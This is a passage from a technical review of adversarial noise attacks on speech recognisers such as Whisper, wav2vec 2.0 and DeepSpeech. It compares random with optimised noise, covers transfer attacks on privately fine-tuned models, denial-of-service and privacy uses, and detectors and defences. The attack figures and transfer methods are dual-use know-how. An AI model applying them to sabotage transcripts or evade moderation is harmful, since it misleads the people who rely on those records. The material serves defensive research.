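*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) covers the linear case. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends it to classifiers with curved decision boundaries that are nearly flat close to the input. Their bounds for purely random noise are loose. For one pair of classes and a probability of 90%, they only place the factor between about 0.3√d and 33√d, even when the attacker may flip the sign of the noise.

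They also studied an attacker who can mix m random noises at any volume. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as the best perturbation. The table applies this formula to the five-second recording and adds a rough calculation for an attacker who can only pick the best of several random noises.

| What the attacker can do | Size relative to the best perturbation | Extra loudness |
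|---|---|---|
| Use one random noise | about 283 times | 49 dB |
| Pick the best of 1,000 random noises | about 87 times | 39 dB |
| Pick the best of 1,000,000 random noises | about 58 times | 35 dB |
| Mix 800 random noises in the best proportions | about 10 times | 20 dB |
| Choose every sample freely | 1 | 0 dB |

Picking the best of many random noises helps surprisingly little, since going from a thousand attempts to a million reduces the noise level needed by less than 4 dB. Mixing is much more effective, even when the attacker controls only 1% of the possible directions.

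Fawzi and colleagues tested the mixing formula on four image networks. When the attacker controlled between 1% and 100% of the directions, the average perturbation was within 10% of the predicted size. In one example, the random noise that made a network label a cauliflower as an artichoke was plainly visible, but the optimised perturbation wasn't.

### Why recognisers only roughly follow the rule

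A recogniser's output for each word depends mostly on a short stretch of audio. If a word lasts 0.3 seconds, d for that word is 4,800 and √d is about 69, or 37 dB. For an attack that aims for a high word error rate, this is probably a better guide than the figure for the whole recording, because the attacker has to cause errors in most of the words.

The spectrogram also reduces the advantage of optimised noise. Random noise adds energy to nearly every cell on average and fills in the quiet ones, so part of its effect builds up, whereas in the linear classifier its effects mostly cancel out.

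The type of random noise also matters. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to correlated noise, in which neighbouring samples depend on each other, as in speech-shaped noise. If a recogniser gives most weight to the frequencies that speech uses, speech-shaped noise should do more damage than white noise of the same power, and optimised noise should have a smaller advantage over it.

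Training a recogniser to ignore ordinary noise may help it tolerate much more of that noise without making it equally resistant to optimised noise, which widens the difference between their effects.

### What errors in random noise reveal

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors in random noise are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Their evidence comes from image classifiers, but the linear model shows how the two kinds of error can be connected.

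If each sample receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the linear classifier makes a mistake with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and r is again the size of the best perturbation. For a given σ, the error rate in random noise therefore determines r, the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

If the error rate is 1%, the best perturbation has size r = 2.33σ. Five seconds of random noise has a size of about 283σ, so the best perturbation is about 121 times smaller, or 42 dB quieter. If better training cuts the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, r grows to 4.75σ. The attacker's perturbation then has to be only 6 dB louder, which is still 36 dB quieter than the random noise.

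Ford and colleagues conclude that robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to ordinary corruption should improve together, and they recommend testing adversarial defences on both. The two also improve together in the calculation, but it suggests that a recogniser can become extremely reliable in random noise while remaining easy to attack.

### Whisper under both kinds of noise

Whisper was a good test of this idea in 2022 because it was unusually robust to random noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj ran it on 75 LibriSpeech recordings with white noise at 0 dB and with non-targeted perturbations at 35 and 40 dB. They computed the perturbations separately for each recording, with full access to the model. For comparison, they also tested a recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech, from the open-source SpeechBrain toolkit.

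| Recogniser | White noise at 0 dB | Optimised noise at 40 dB | Optimised noise at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper base | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

All the recognisers had word error rates below 4% on the clean recordings. White noise at 0 dB and optimised noise at 40 dB raised Whisper large's word error rate by almost the same amount, although the white noise had 10,000 times the power. This 40 dB difference is close to the 37 dB that the calculation for a single word suggests, though the match may be partly luck.

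Whisper small's error rate was 37 points lower than the SpeechBrain recogniser's in white noise, but the two were within 2 points of each other in optimised noise. Whisper's varied training data therefore helped against white noise but not against optimised noise. Larger Whisper models resisted both kinds of noise better, so size or capacity may have helped against optimised noise.

Olivier and Raj also tried capping the change to any sample at the same limit for every recording. The added noise then averaged about 49 dB, and Whisper large still had a word error rate of 38.8%. A fixed limit allows relatively more noise in quiet recordings, so the attack was a little louder on some clips than the average indicates.

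Multilingual Whisper is also vulnerable because it first identifies the language, and that decision affects every word that follows. With noise at 45 dB, the researchers made the medium model choose the wrong language. Its word error rate rose above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian, two languages with little Whisper training data, and rose less on English and Italian. They also found a single noise signal, at almost 40 dB, that raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points in every language tested. An attacker could prepare this signal in advance without knowing what anyone would say.

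These experiments added the noise directly to audio files. They don't show that the same perturbations would work through a loudspeaker in a room.

### Attacking private models through public ones

The Whisper attacks needed access to the model's parameters. Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings (fine-tuning) and keep the resulting model private. In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues tested whether keeping the model private protects it from attack.

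They fine-tuned four public recognisers on about 30 hours of Common Voice speech in each of three languages, Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Two were versions of Whisper, and the other two, which use CTC, were a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and Meta's MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages. They used only the public model to compute non-targeted noise at 27 dB for each test recording, with about four hours of recordings per language, then played the noisy recordings to the private, fine-tuned model.

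The average word error rate of the private models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The least affected of the twelve models, a Polish version of Whisper large-v3 turbo, had an error rate of 68.4%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%.

The Polish results allow a direct comparison with random noise, because Nafez and colleagues also mixed babble into the same test set:

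| Fine-tuned Polish recogniser | Clean speech | Babble at 15 dB | Optimised noise at 27 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6% | 12.9% | 86.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| MMS | 8.9% | 15.6% | 84.0% |

The babble had about 16 times the power of the optimised noise. It added 3.3 points to Whisper's error rate, while the optimised noise added 77.1.

Relative to the speech, the noise in Zeng and colleagues' experiment had about 2,000 times as much power as the noise in Nafez and colleagues' experiment (signal-to-noise ratios of −6 dB and 27 dB). Both studies report word error rates above 80%. The comparison is only illustrative, because the studies used different recognisers, languages and recordings. Zeng and colleagues' attacker needed no knowledge of any recogniser, while Nafez and colleagues' attacker needed the public model and a separate computation for every recording.

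### Invented text and broken words

Nafez and colleagues describe Whisper's errors under attack as mostly insertions, and those of the CTC recognisers as mostly substitutions and deletions. Their explanation is that Whisper's decoder can keep producing text without any basis in the audio, while the number of frames limits how much text a CTC recogniser can produce.

The explanation is convincing, but the paper supports it with examples rather than counts, and one of the examples doesn't fit. The Portuguese sentence about a late train has ten words, and the subtitling credit that Whisper wrote instead has seven. The two have no words in common, so the standard alignment gives seven substitutions, three deletions and no insertions, even though Whisper invented all seven words.

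CTC recognisers can also insert many words. In a Polish example, "zbiory byty obfite" became "z biory ble o bfte". The three words turned into five fragments, giving three substitutions and two insertions, or a word error rate of 167%.

The transcripts clearly show the difference between fluent invention and broken words, but determining which error type dominates requires the substitution, deletion and insertion counts for each recogniser. The overall error rates give only a minimum for insertions. Under direct attack, the public MMS model reached 171.0% on Portuguese and Whisper medium reached 164.2% on Arabic. Only insertions can push the rate above 100%, so MMS must have inserted at least 71 words per 100 spoken and Whisper at least 64, though Whisper may have inserted many more.

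### Transfer and shared ancestry

In *Hearing the Unspoken* (June 2026), Xie, Cullen and colleagues reported a result that seems to conflict with this easy transfer. They attacked live speech, so they had to prepare the noise before the speaker said the words it would cover. Their software listened to the first few seconds, used a language model to predict the next words, and generated three seconds of noise at 20 dB.

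The noise was optimised against an English wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC. In the most successful setting, it raised the word error rate from 2.05% to 35.6%. These rates were measured over the full recordings, although the noise covered only three seconds. White noise at the same level changed the error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

The researchers then tested the altered recordings on two other recognisers. The word error rate of HuBERT, another CTC model from Meta, reached 19.05% in the same setting and averaged 11.3% over all twelve settings. Whisper small's word error rate was about 4% on clean recordings, and four attacks raised it by an average of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

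The linear classifier helps reconcile this with the results from fine-tuned models. Suppose an attacker computes the best perturbation for a model with weights w₁ and uses it on a model with weights w₂. If θ is the angle between w₁ and w₂, the perturbation has to be 1/cos θ times as large as one made for the second model to have the same effect.

| Relationship between the models | cos θ | Extra loudness needed |
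|---|---|---|
| Identical directions | 1 | 0 dB |
| Closely related | 0.5 | 6 dB |
| Weakly related | 0.1 | 20 dB |
| Unrelated, with d = 80,000 | about 1/283 | about 49 dB |

Optimised noise works no better than random noise against a model unrelated to the one it was optimised on. Fine-tuning starts from the public model's parameters and usually changes them only modestly, so the private model keeps many of the same weaknesses. This is why fine-tuning on even 1,000 hours of new speech made so little difference.

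In their transfer tests, Nafez and colleagues computed the noise either on the public model from which the private one was fine-tuned or on another model fine-tuned from that public model. They did not test whether noise computed on a CTC model also works on Whisper. Xie and colleagues did, and found almost no effect. The two results can therefore both be true.

Similarities other than shared ancestry also matter. HuBERT isn't descended from wav2vec 2.0, but both take raw audio, were trained first on unlabelled speech and then on the same LibriSpeech transcripts, and use CTC. Whisper differs in its input, training and decoder. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't show that the decoder alone protected Whisper.

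The weakness of the attack may also explain part of the result. Whisper could use the clean speech on either side of the three altered seconds as context. The median word error rate inside those three seconds was 0% in every test on Whisper, so the low error rate wasn't simply a result of counting the clean words around them. Unlike Nafez and colleagues, who did so for their private models, Xie and colleagues didn't optimise noise separately for each recording before testing it on Whisper. A stronger attack on a CTC model might transfer better.

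The direct attack on wav2vec 2.0 was probably far from optimal. Xie and colleagues optimised noise for each recording using the full audio, but the word error rate reached only 17.0%, less than half the rate their noise generator achieved from one second of audio. An optimiser with more information should be able to do at least as well, so these figures don't measure the recogniser's worst-case vulnerability.

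### Random noise as a defence

Random noise can also make an attack harder. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds fresh random noise to each recording before transcribing it. If the added noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation, the clean and attacked recordings become nearly indistinguishable to the recogniser. The recogniser must still transcribe speech accurately through the added noise, which usually means training it on noisy speech.

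*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, EMNLP 2021) adapted this method to whole sentences. A classifier can process many noisy copies of an input and choose the most common answer, but 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically gave 100 different transcripts. Olivier and Raj therefore made 16 noisy copies and combined their transcripts word by word.

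Training on noisy speech was essential for DeepSpeech2, a CTC recogniser. At the higher of the two noise levels tested, roughly 7 to 11 dB, its word error rate was 63% without noise training and 16% with it. Voting then lowered this to 12%, compared with 9.7% for the original recogniser on clean audio.

The 63% also shows that a recogniser in the DeepSpeech family could fail on most words in white noise that listeners would easily hear through. If the target in Zeng and colleagues' experiment was equally fragile, they could have made a more convincing case at around 9 dB than at −6 dB.

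Olivier and Raj then attacked the defended recogniser, adapting the attack to the random noise. The undefended DeepSpeech2 reached a word error rate of 100% with optimised noise at 25 dB. The defended versions reached that level only at 10 to 15 dB, which means the noise needed roughly 10 to 30 times as much power. The defence is a substantial improvement because noise that loud is easy to hear. The test used 100 recordings. Every noise-trained version also had smoothing and voting, so the results don't show how much protection noise training gives by itself.

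The same paper proves a guarantee, but it covers only very faint perturbations. If the recogniser keeps its word error rate below a chosen limit with probability p in the defender's noise, then the probability stays above 50% for any perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With p = 99%, R is 2.33σ, the same distance as in the earlier calculation for a 1% error rate. In a five-second recording, a perturbation of that size is 42 dB quieter than the defender's noise. If the defender adds noise at 10 dB, the guarantee covers only perturbations at 52 dB or quieter, which excludes nearly all the attacks described here. Checking the guarantee would also take thousands of transcriptions per recording. The defence worked much better in practice than the guarantee implies, but that protection may not hold if attackers find a stronger method.

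Olivier and Raj later found that smoothing also partly protected Whisper. They added random noise to recordings for the base model without retraining it. Under attack at 35 dB, the model's word error rate fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but its error rate on clean speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. More smoothing noise made both results worse. They don't say whether the attack accounted for the smoothing, so the protection could be weaker against an attacker who knows about it.

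Removing noise isn't a reliable defence. Nafez and colleagues put a standard speech denoiser in front of a Portuguese version of Whisper medium, and the word error rate under attack fell only from 83.6% to 62.5%. A second method, which cleans the audio with a generative model, lowered it to 54.4% but raised the error rate on clean speech from 12.5% to 29.4%.

Training on optimised noise worked better. The standard approach computes new attacks on the model throughout training and teaches it to transcribe them correctly. TransferBreaker, the method that Nafez and colleagues developed, concentrates on perturbations that work on the public model, since those are the ones an outsider can make. It also uses perturbations that affect both the public and private models, and trains the encoder to produce similar output for clean and attacked speech. These are the averages over all twelve combinations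 of model and language:

| Training method | WER on clean speech | WER under attack from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard training on attacks | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker is less effective against attackers who know how it works. They can train a similar model with the same method and use it to compute the noise. In the Polish and Portuguese tests, this raised the average word error rate of the defended models to 43.1%. Attackers with full access to the defended model produced word error rates between 54.5% and 61.0%. TransferBreaker removes much of the weakness that a private model inherits, but it doesn't make the model safe if its parameters leak.

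Training on optimised noise also helped with random noise. Babble at 15 dB added 3.3 to 10.4 points to the word error rates of the ordinary Polish models, but only 1.2 to 3.9 points to those of the TransferBreaker models. This fits Ford and colleagues' view that the two kinds of robustness are connected. The benefit did not always make up for the loss of accuracy on clean speech. In babble, the TransferBreaker version of Whisper medium had a word error rate of 13.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 12.9%.

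## Why a wrong transcript counts as a weaker attack than a chosen one

An attacker with white-box access can use optimised noise to choose what the recogniser writes, not just to raise the word error rate. Zeng and colleagues concentrated on targeted attacks because a non-targeted example "cannot make the ASR system issue an attacker-desired command", which they say is why the leading audio attacks of the time were all targeted. Carlini and Wagner similarly describe untargeted audio examples as "usually not interesting". That view makes sense for an attacker who wants to give orders to a voice assistant, but much less for one who only needs the transcript to be wrong.

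### What control over the transcript is worth

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 recordings in the Common Voice test set and picked ten wrong sentences at random for each. Their attack made DeepSpeech output the exact sentence every time, and they would have counted a single misspelling as a failure. They also tried several variations. Distortion compares peak levels, and a more negative number means quieter noise:

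| What the attack made DeepSpeech write | Distortion |
|---|---|
| A chosen sentence | −31 dB on average |
| A chosen sentence, with an improved method that works only on greedy decoding | −38 dB on average |
| A chosen sentence, starting from classical music without speech | −20 dB on average |
| Text at 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output | −18 dB on average |
| Nothing | below −45 dB |

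Each extra character in the target phrase required noise about 0.1 dB louder, so 50 more characters would add only about 5 dB. Zeng and colleagues' random noise was far louder and did not let them choose the transcript. The targeted attack is better for someone who wants a voice assistant to unlock a door.

The targeted attack was also fragile, because random noise too faint to affect ordinary recordings could remove the hidden sentence. Making the attack survive such noise raised the distortion by about 10 dB, and making it survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB. None of the examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Loud random noise causes errors more dependably because it has no precise pattern for playback or compression to destroy.

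Targeted attacks have since overcome some of these limits. Other researchers had working over-the-air examples by the end of 2018. Carlini and Wagner also left open whether a single added signal could work on any recording. *DUAP* (2026) cites later work that achieved this for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

An attacker doesn't always want more control, though. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes attacks that play a short audio clip before the victim speaks. In the targeted version, the recogniser outputs the same fixed text whatever the victim says. Another version manipulates the start of the output but leaves the victim's own words intact, because a completely fabricated transcript would be easy to detect.

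### An easier goal

A targeted attack that produces a chosen wrong transcript also succeeds as a non-targeted attack, which only has to cause an error. The quietest noise that causes any error therefore can't be louder than the quietest noise that produces the chosen transcript.

An empty transcript has a word error rate of 100%, so a non-targeted attacker with white-box access to DeepSpeech could reach 100% by making it output nothing, with distortion below −45 dB. Carlini and Wagner suggest that silence is easier to produce than words because the attacker only has to suppress sounds, not create new ones. They also found that a simple method that changes the audio in a single step could make DeepSpeech produce a wrong transcript but not a chosen sentence.

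Papers on image classifiers disagree about which kind of attack is stronger. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful". *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) concludes the opposite, because untargeted attacks reduced its classifiers' accuracy much more than targeted ones did. In its tests on small colour photographs, one targeted attack lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, and a variant raised it. An attack that raises accuracy has failed, so the settings may explain part of this result.

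The disagreement is mostly about what "stronger" means. A targeted attack is stronger in that the attacker chooses the result. With the same amount of noise, though, the best non-targeted attack causes at least as many errors as the best targeted one.

### Harmless errors and audible noise

Many wrong transcripts do no damage. In *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (The Gradient, 2018), Hugh Zhang describes non-targeted attacks as usually harmless. In his example, "I'm taking a walk in Central Park" becomes "I am taking a walk in Central Park". A targeted attack could turn the same recording into "Call 911 immediately!"

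The example is weaker than its word error rate of 29% suggests, because the recogniser hasn't really made a mistake. The rate comes from one substitution and one insertion against seven reference words, and Whisper's normaliser would reduce it to 0% by expanding the contraction. At a word error rate above 80%, very little of the sentence is likely to be transcribed correctly, and harmless differences like this one can't account for most of the errors.

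A non-targeted attack is weaker than a targeted one because the attacker can't choose which words change. An attacker using random noise can only hope that it changes an important word, such as "not".

Loud noise also gives the attack away. A person who hears a hiss louder than their own voice can move to another room, repeat the request or type it. However, secrecy matters less often than the emphasis on inaudible noise suggests. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a hidden command to a voice assistant is only interesting if someone in the room mustn't become suspicious and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. If nobody is listening, the attacker could play an ordinary spoken command.

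Asking for confirmation also defends against chosen commands and takes little time. The Gradient notes that ten extra seconds is an acceptable delay for a voice-controlled device. Confirmation doesn't help a user whose requests the device never transcribes correctly.

Sometimes people notice the change but don't object. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an illegal stream of a boxing match, whose viewers will tolerate obvious alterations as long as they can enjoy the fight.

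Some people read the transcript later without hearing the audio, so they can't notice that the two don't match. If noise makes Whisper invent a fluent sentence, these readers may act on it even though the attacker didn't choose it.

### When any failure is enough

A denial-of-service attack tries to stop a system from working, so the attacker doesn't care what the wrong output is. In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) tested such an attack on a small classifier that recognises 35 spoken words. They computed a one-second sound meant to interfere with any command at any moment, without knowing what the user would say.

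In an office, they played 100 recorded commands through a phone and then through a portable speaker, each about 30 cm from the device with the classifier. A second phone beside the device repeated the attack sound. These are the error rates at the louder of two settings, with distortion of about −27 dB in the audio files:

| Source of the commands | No attack | Random noise | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
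| Phone | 37% | 48% | 78% |
| Portable speaker | 20% | 48% | 74% |

Gong and colleagues highlight the 78% error rate, but the classifier already got 37% of those commands wrong without any attack. The attack added 41 percentage points on the phone and 54 on the speaker, so its effect was larger where the final error rate was lower. Random noise within the same amplitude limit added 11 and 28 points, respectively. The test was small and used single words, but it shows that an attacker can make a voice interface nearly useless without controlling its output. The sound was quiet, though people very close to the attacking phone could hear it.

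An attack can also deny service by causing too much output. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes a white-box attack that makes language models with speech input generate excessively long responses, which leaves the service less available to other users.

Written records and captions are much less useful if readers can't rely on them, and a keyword search misses a recording if the recogniser got the keyword wrong. Nafez and colleagues also say an attacker might want unreliable transcripts to evade automatic moderation and compliance monitoring. They give these uses as motivation for their work and didn't measure how well an attack would serve any of them.

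#### Noise as a privacy tool

Some people want their own speech to be hard to transcribe. Huang, Wei and colleagues built a device that protects conversations from hidden microphones by transmitting ultrasound (*Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege*, 2024). People in the room can't hear the ultrasound, but a microphone's electronics convert it into audible noise on the recording. The noise consists of overlapping vowels and consonants, preferably from the speaker's own voice, so that software has trouble separating it from the conversation. Someone with a copy of the noise can remove much of it from an authorised recording.

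Huang and colleagues compared this with noise made from one, two or three streams of continuous speech. They ran the recordings through software that separates voices, then through a program that reduces the remaining noise. After this processing, louder speech noise didn't always cause more errors. With one interfering voice, the word error rate began to fall once the signal-to-noise ratio dropped below about 1 dB. The turning points were about −3 dB for two voices and −4.8 dB for three.

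A likely reason is that separation software can distinguish the voices more easily when one is clearly louder. Louder noise therefore doesn't always make an attack stronger when the defender can clean the audio. The result applies only to processed recordings, so it doesn't show that louder noise makes unprocessed speech easier to recognise.

The device also has to defeat human eavesdroppers. Fifteen listeners got 76% of the words wrong in digital recordings with the phoneme noise at −1 dB, compared with 64% in recordings with white noise and 27% in clear ones. Their high error rate on clear speech suggests that the conditions were difficult for them, so the figures may not apply to other listeners. But if people can't follow the speech either, the recordings aren't adversarial examples even under the broad definition.

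Other privacy tools are closer to an adversarial attack. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) introduces AudioShield, which adds optimised noise to a user's speech before it reaches the calling software. The user doesn't know which recogniser an eavesdropper will use, so the noise has to work on recognisers it wasn't optimised against. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) applies the idea to recordings that clinicians share, and cites earlier work that disrupts transcription while preserving the voice's rhythm and intonation.

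A privacy tool needs a higher error rate than most attacks do. At a word error rate of 80%, a recogniser may still get one word in five right, and one of those words could be a name. An average can understate this risk. In Huang and colleagues' over-the-air tests, the average word error rate was 85.8% at ratios below −4 dB, but the lowest result was 68.6%.

### A weaker attack but a stronger guarantee

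A guarantee against all non-targeted attacks is harder to achieve than one against targeted attacks alone, even though non-targeted attacks are called "weaker", because it must rule out targeted attacks as well.

Let y be the correct transcript of a recording x, and let B contain every perturbation within some noise limit. A complete guarantee against non-targeted attacks says that

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in B

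A recogniser outputs only one transcript for each input. If it always outputs y, it can never output a different text t that an attacker has chosen. This holds for every t, so the defender doesn't need to consider each target separately.

An attacker may be able to cause a wrong transcript without being able to choose which one. Suppose a recogniser returned an empty transcript whenever it received noisy audio. Any noisy recording of speech would be a successful non-targeted attack, but an attacker could never use noise to make the recogniser output "unlock the door".

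*Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) shows that if a classifier gives the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − η under every allowed perturbation, then it gives any particular wrong answer with a probability of at most η. The paper describes non-targeted attacks as "easier to mount, but harder to defend" against, which is a better summary than "weaker". Nafez and colleagues make the same point about speech, although their defence, TransferBreaker, doesn't provide such a guarantee.

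The argument assumes that the recogniser transcribed the clean recording correctly. B includes the case where δ is zero, so a single mistake on the clean audio breaks the guarantee even without added noise. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* similarly notes that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs no change for 20% of the inputs.

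A fully correct transcript is hard to guarantee for long sentences. If a recogniser gets 95% of words right and its errors are independent, it transcribes a 20-word sentence perfectly only about 36% of the time.

Requiring only that noise never changes the recogniser's answer, so f(x + δ) = f(x), does not always stop an attacker from getting the desired text. If the recogniser already mishears a clean "turn on the heating" as "turn off the heating", it can meet this requirement by making the same mistake when noise is added. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers define adversarial examples this way, by comparing the output with the original one.

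A more practical guarantee would keep the word error rate below a set limit for every perturbation in B. This would rule out any target transcript whose word error rate against the correct one is above the limit, but not targets that differ by only a few words. "Turn off the heating" has a word error rate of just 25% against "turn on the heating", and dropping "not" from a longer message could stay within a much stricter limit. This guarantee against non-targeted attacks therefore excludes most targeted attacks, but it may still allow some of those most useful to an attacker.

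### Whether random noise is adversarial

Zeng and colleagues call their noisy recordings non-targeted adversarial examples, although they didn't tailor the noise to any recogniser. The best argument for the label comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who observe that researchers have no consistent definition and adopt one that covers any input an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Their main criterion is that an adversary supplied the input. A real attacker has no reason to compute faint noise if putting a noisy fan next to the microphone also works, so a definition that excluded the fan would miss a practical threat.

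This definition is awkward because the same audio file would be an adversarial example if an attacker had switched on the fan but an ordinary noisy recording if the owner had, and nobody could tell which it was from the sound.

Gilmer and colleagues make the best argument against the label in the same paper. They explain that an attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from that distribution and train on them, which is essentially how recognisers became better at handling everyday noise. Optimised noise is harder to defend against because the attacker can recompute it for the retrained model.

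Random testing estimates how often a recogniser fails on average, while an adversarial attack looks for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately might find one quickly.

Gong and colleagues give a more persuasive example of damaging random noise than the one at −6 dB. They trained the recogniser DeepSpeech2 on audiobooks, and random noise with a distortion of −28 dB raised its word error rate from 23.6% to 93.2%. The distortion figure compares peaks, and speech has higher peaks for its average power than random noise does, so the signal-to-noise ratio was probably well below 28 dB. But listeners should still have been able to follow the speech easily. Gong and colleagues used the random noise as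 a baseline attack, and their optimised noise raised the word error rate to 99.9%.

On balance, Zeng and colleagues' experiment is better described as a test of ordinary robustness. Their noise didn't depend on a recogniser, and they had no evidence that people could follow the speech well enough to satisfy even the broad definition. An attacker could still use loud noise, so a security assessment should include it. "Adversarial" fits better if the attacker selects the noise by testing it on a recogniser.

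## How other detectors respond to non-targeted attacks

MVP-Ears flagged more than 90% of Zeng and colleagues' noisy recordings by comparing the transcripts from several recognisers. Most other detectors use only one recogniser. Some alter the audio slightly and check whether the transcript changes, while others examine the probabilities the recogniser used to select its words. Both approaches depend on adversarial speech giving a less stable or less confident transcript than ordinary speech.

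This makes sense for quiet optimised noise, which a small change can spoil, but loud random noise is less fragile. Loud noise may still make the transcript unstable, but so does busy street noise, so these detectors, like MVP-Ears, will probably flag both.

### Noise flooding and single words

Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how much random noise it takes to change a recogniser's answer. Their method works like this:

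1. Run the recogniser on the recording and store its answer.
2. Generate random noise in which every sample lies between −ε and ε, starting with ε = 50 on a scale that goes up to 32,767.
3. Add the noise to the recording and run the recogniser again.
4. If the answer is the same, raise ε by 50 and try again with new noise. Stop when the answer changes or ε reaches a maximum.

The final value of ε is the flooding score. A low score means a little noise was enough to change the answer, which suggests an attack. Rajaratnam and Kalita calculated five scores per recording, one with noise at all frequencies and four with noise in a single band 2,000 Hz wide. A classifier built from decision trees then combined the five scores.

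The combined detector had a precision (the share of flagged recordings that were adversarial) of 91.8% and a recall, or defence rate, of 93.5%. The test set had 856 adversarial and 900 benign recordings, so these figures imply about 71 false alarms, or a false positive rate of 8%.

Rajaratnam and Kalita attacked a speech recogniser with a genetic algorithm designed to turn one word into another, such as "yes" into "no". They made 1,800 examples and kept the 1,672 that the recogniser got wrong, whether or not it output the target word. Some of these may therefore have succeeded only as non-targeted attacks, but there are no separate results for them.

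All the recordings were single words from a list of ten, which suits this method because the answer either changes or doesn't. A sentence is harder, since even faint noise can change a word somewhere. Dong, Yan and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, therefore measured the size of the change. They added noise once and calculated a change rate:

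CR = min(D, L) / L

D is the edit distance between the transcripts before and after adding the noise, and L is the length of the first transcript. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed a clean recording as "she had her dark suiting greacy wash water all year". After the researchers added noise, "her dark suiting" became "yedark sutin", a character change rate of about 10%. DeepSpeech transcribed an adversarial version of the recording as "this is an adversarial example", but with added noise the transcript returned to nearly the original sentence, so almost every character changed. The detection rate reached 94%. All of these attacks were targeted, and a large change is expected when a hidden sentence disappears.

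### WaveGuard on targeted and non-targeted attacks

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) also compares transcripts before and after changing the audio, but most of its changes remove detail instead of adding noise. It flags a recording if the character error rate between the two transcripts is above a threshold.

They used 100 Common Voice recordings and made an adversarial version of each one with every attack. Three of the attacks were targeted. The fourth was non-targeted and used a single noise signal, computed once, that disrupts whatever speech it is added to. Its samples never exceeded 400 on the 16-bit scale, or about 1.2% of the maximum. Here is how often the detector labelled recordings correctly:

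| Change to the audio | Targeted attacks | Non-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the sampling rate, then restore it | 100% | 88% |
| Round each sample to 6 bits | 95–99% | 88% |
| Weaken very low and high frequencies | 99.5–100% | 86% |
| Convert to a compressed spectrogram and back | 100% | 92% |
| Rebuild the speech from a model of the vocal tract | 100% | 83% |

Hussain and colleagues explain that the non-targeted noise distorts the original words, while a targeted attack replaces them with a very different phrase. Undoing a targeted attack therefore changes more of the transcript. Zeng and colleagues give a similar reason for MVP-Ears's lower defence rate on noisy speech.

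Some of the non-targeted attacks were also weak. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the transcript by more than 50%, measured in characters, and 81% met that standard. If the test included any of the others, they would have been harder to detect because there was less damage to undo.

WaveGuard would probably flag many recordings at −6 dB, because when noise makes the words hard to recognise, a small change to the sound can easily change the transcript. The test included no benign recordings with added noise, so it doesn't show whether the detector would flag those too. At most, a few of the benign Common Voice clips may already have had some background noise.

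### DistriBlock and the recogniser's confidence

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, looked for attacks in the probabilities that a recogniser gives the tokens in its vocabulary at each step, on the theory that an attack makes the recogniser less certain. One measure of uncertainty is the entropy:

H = −Σ_i p(i) · log p(i)

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens. If their probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is 0.11 (using natural logarithms). If they are 40%, 30% and 30%, the entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10.

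The researchers calculated six such statistics at every step, including the median and maximum probability and how much the probabilities changed from one step to the next. They summarised each statistic over the recording in four ways, which gave 24 scores. The best score overall was the median probability at each step, averaged over the recording. When the recogniser gives one token nearly all the probability, almost all the others are near zero, and so is the median. The median rises when the recogniser spreads the probability over many tokens.

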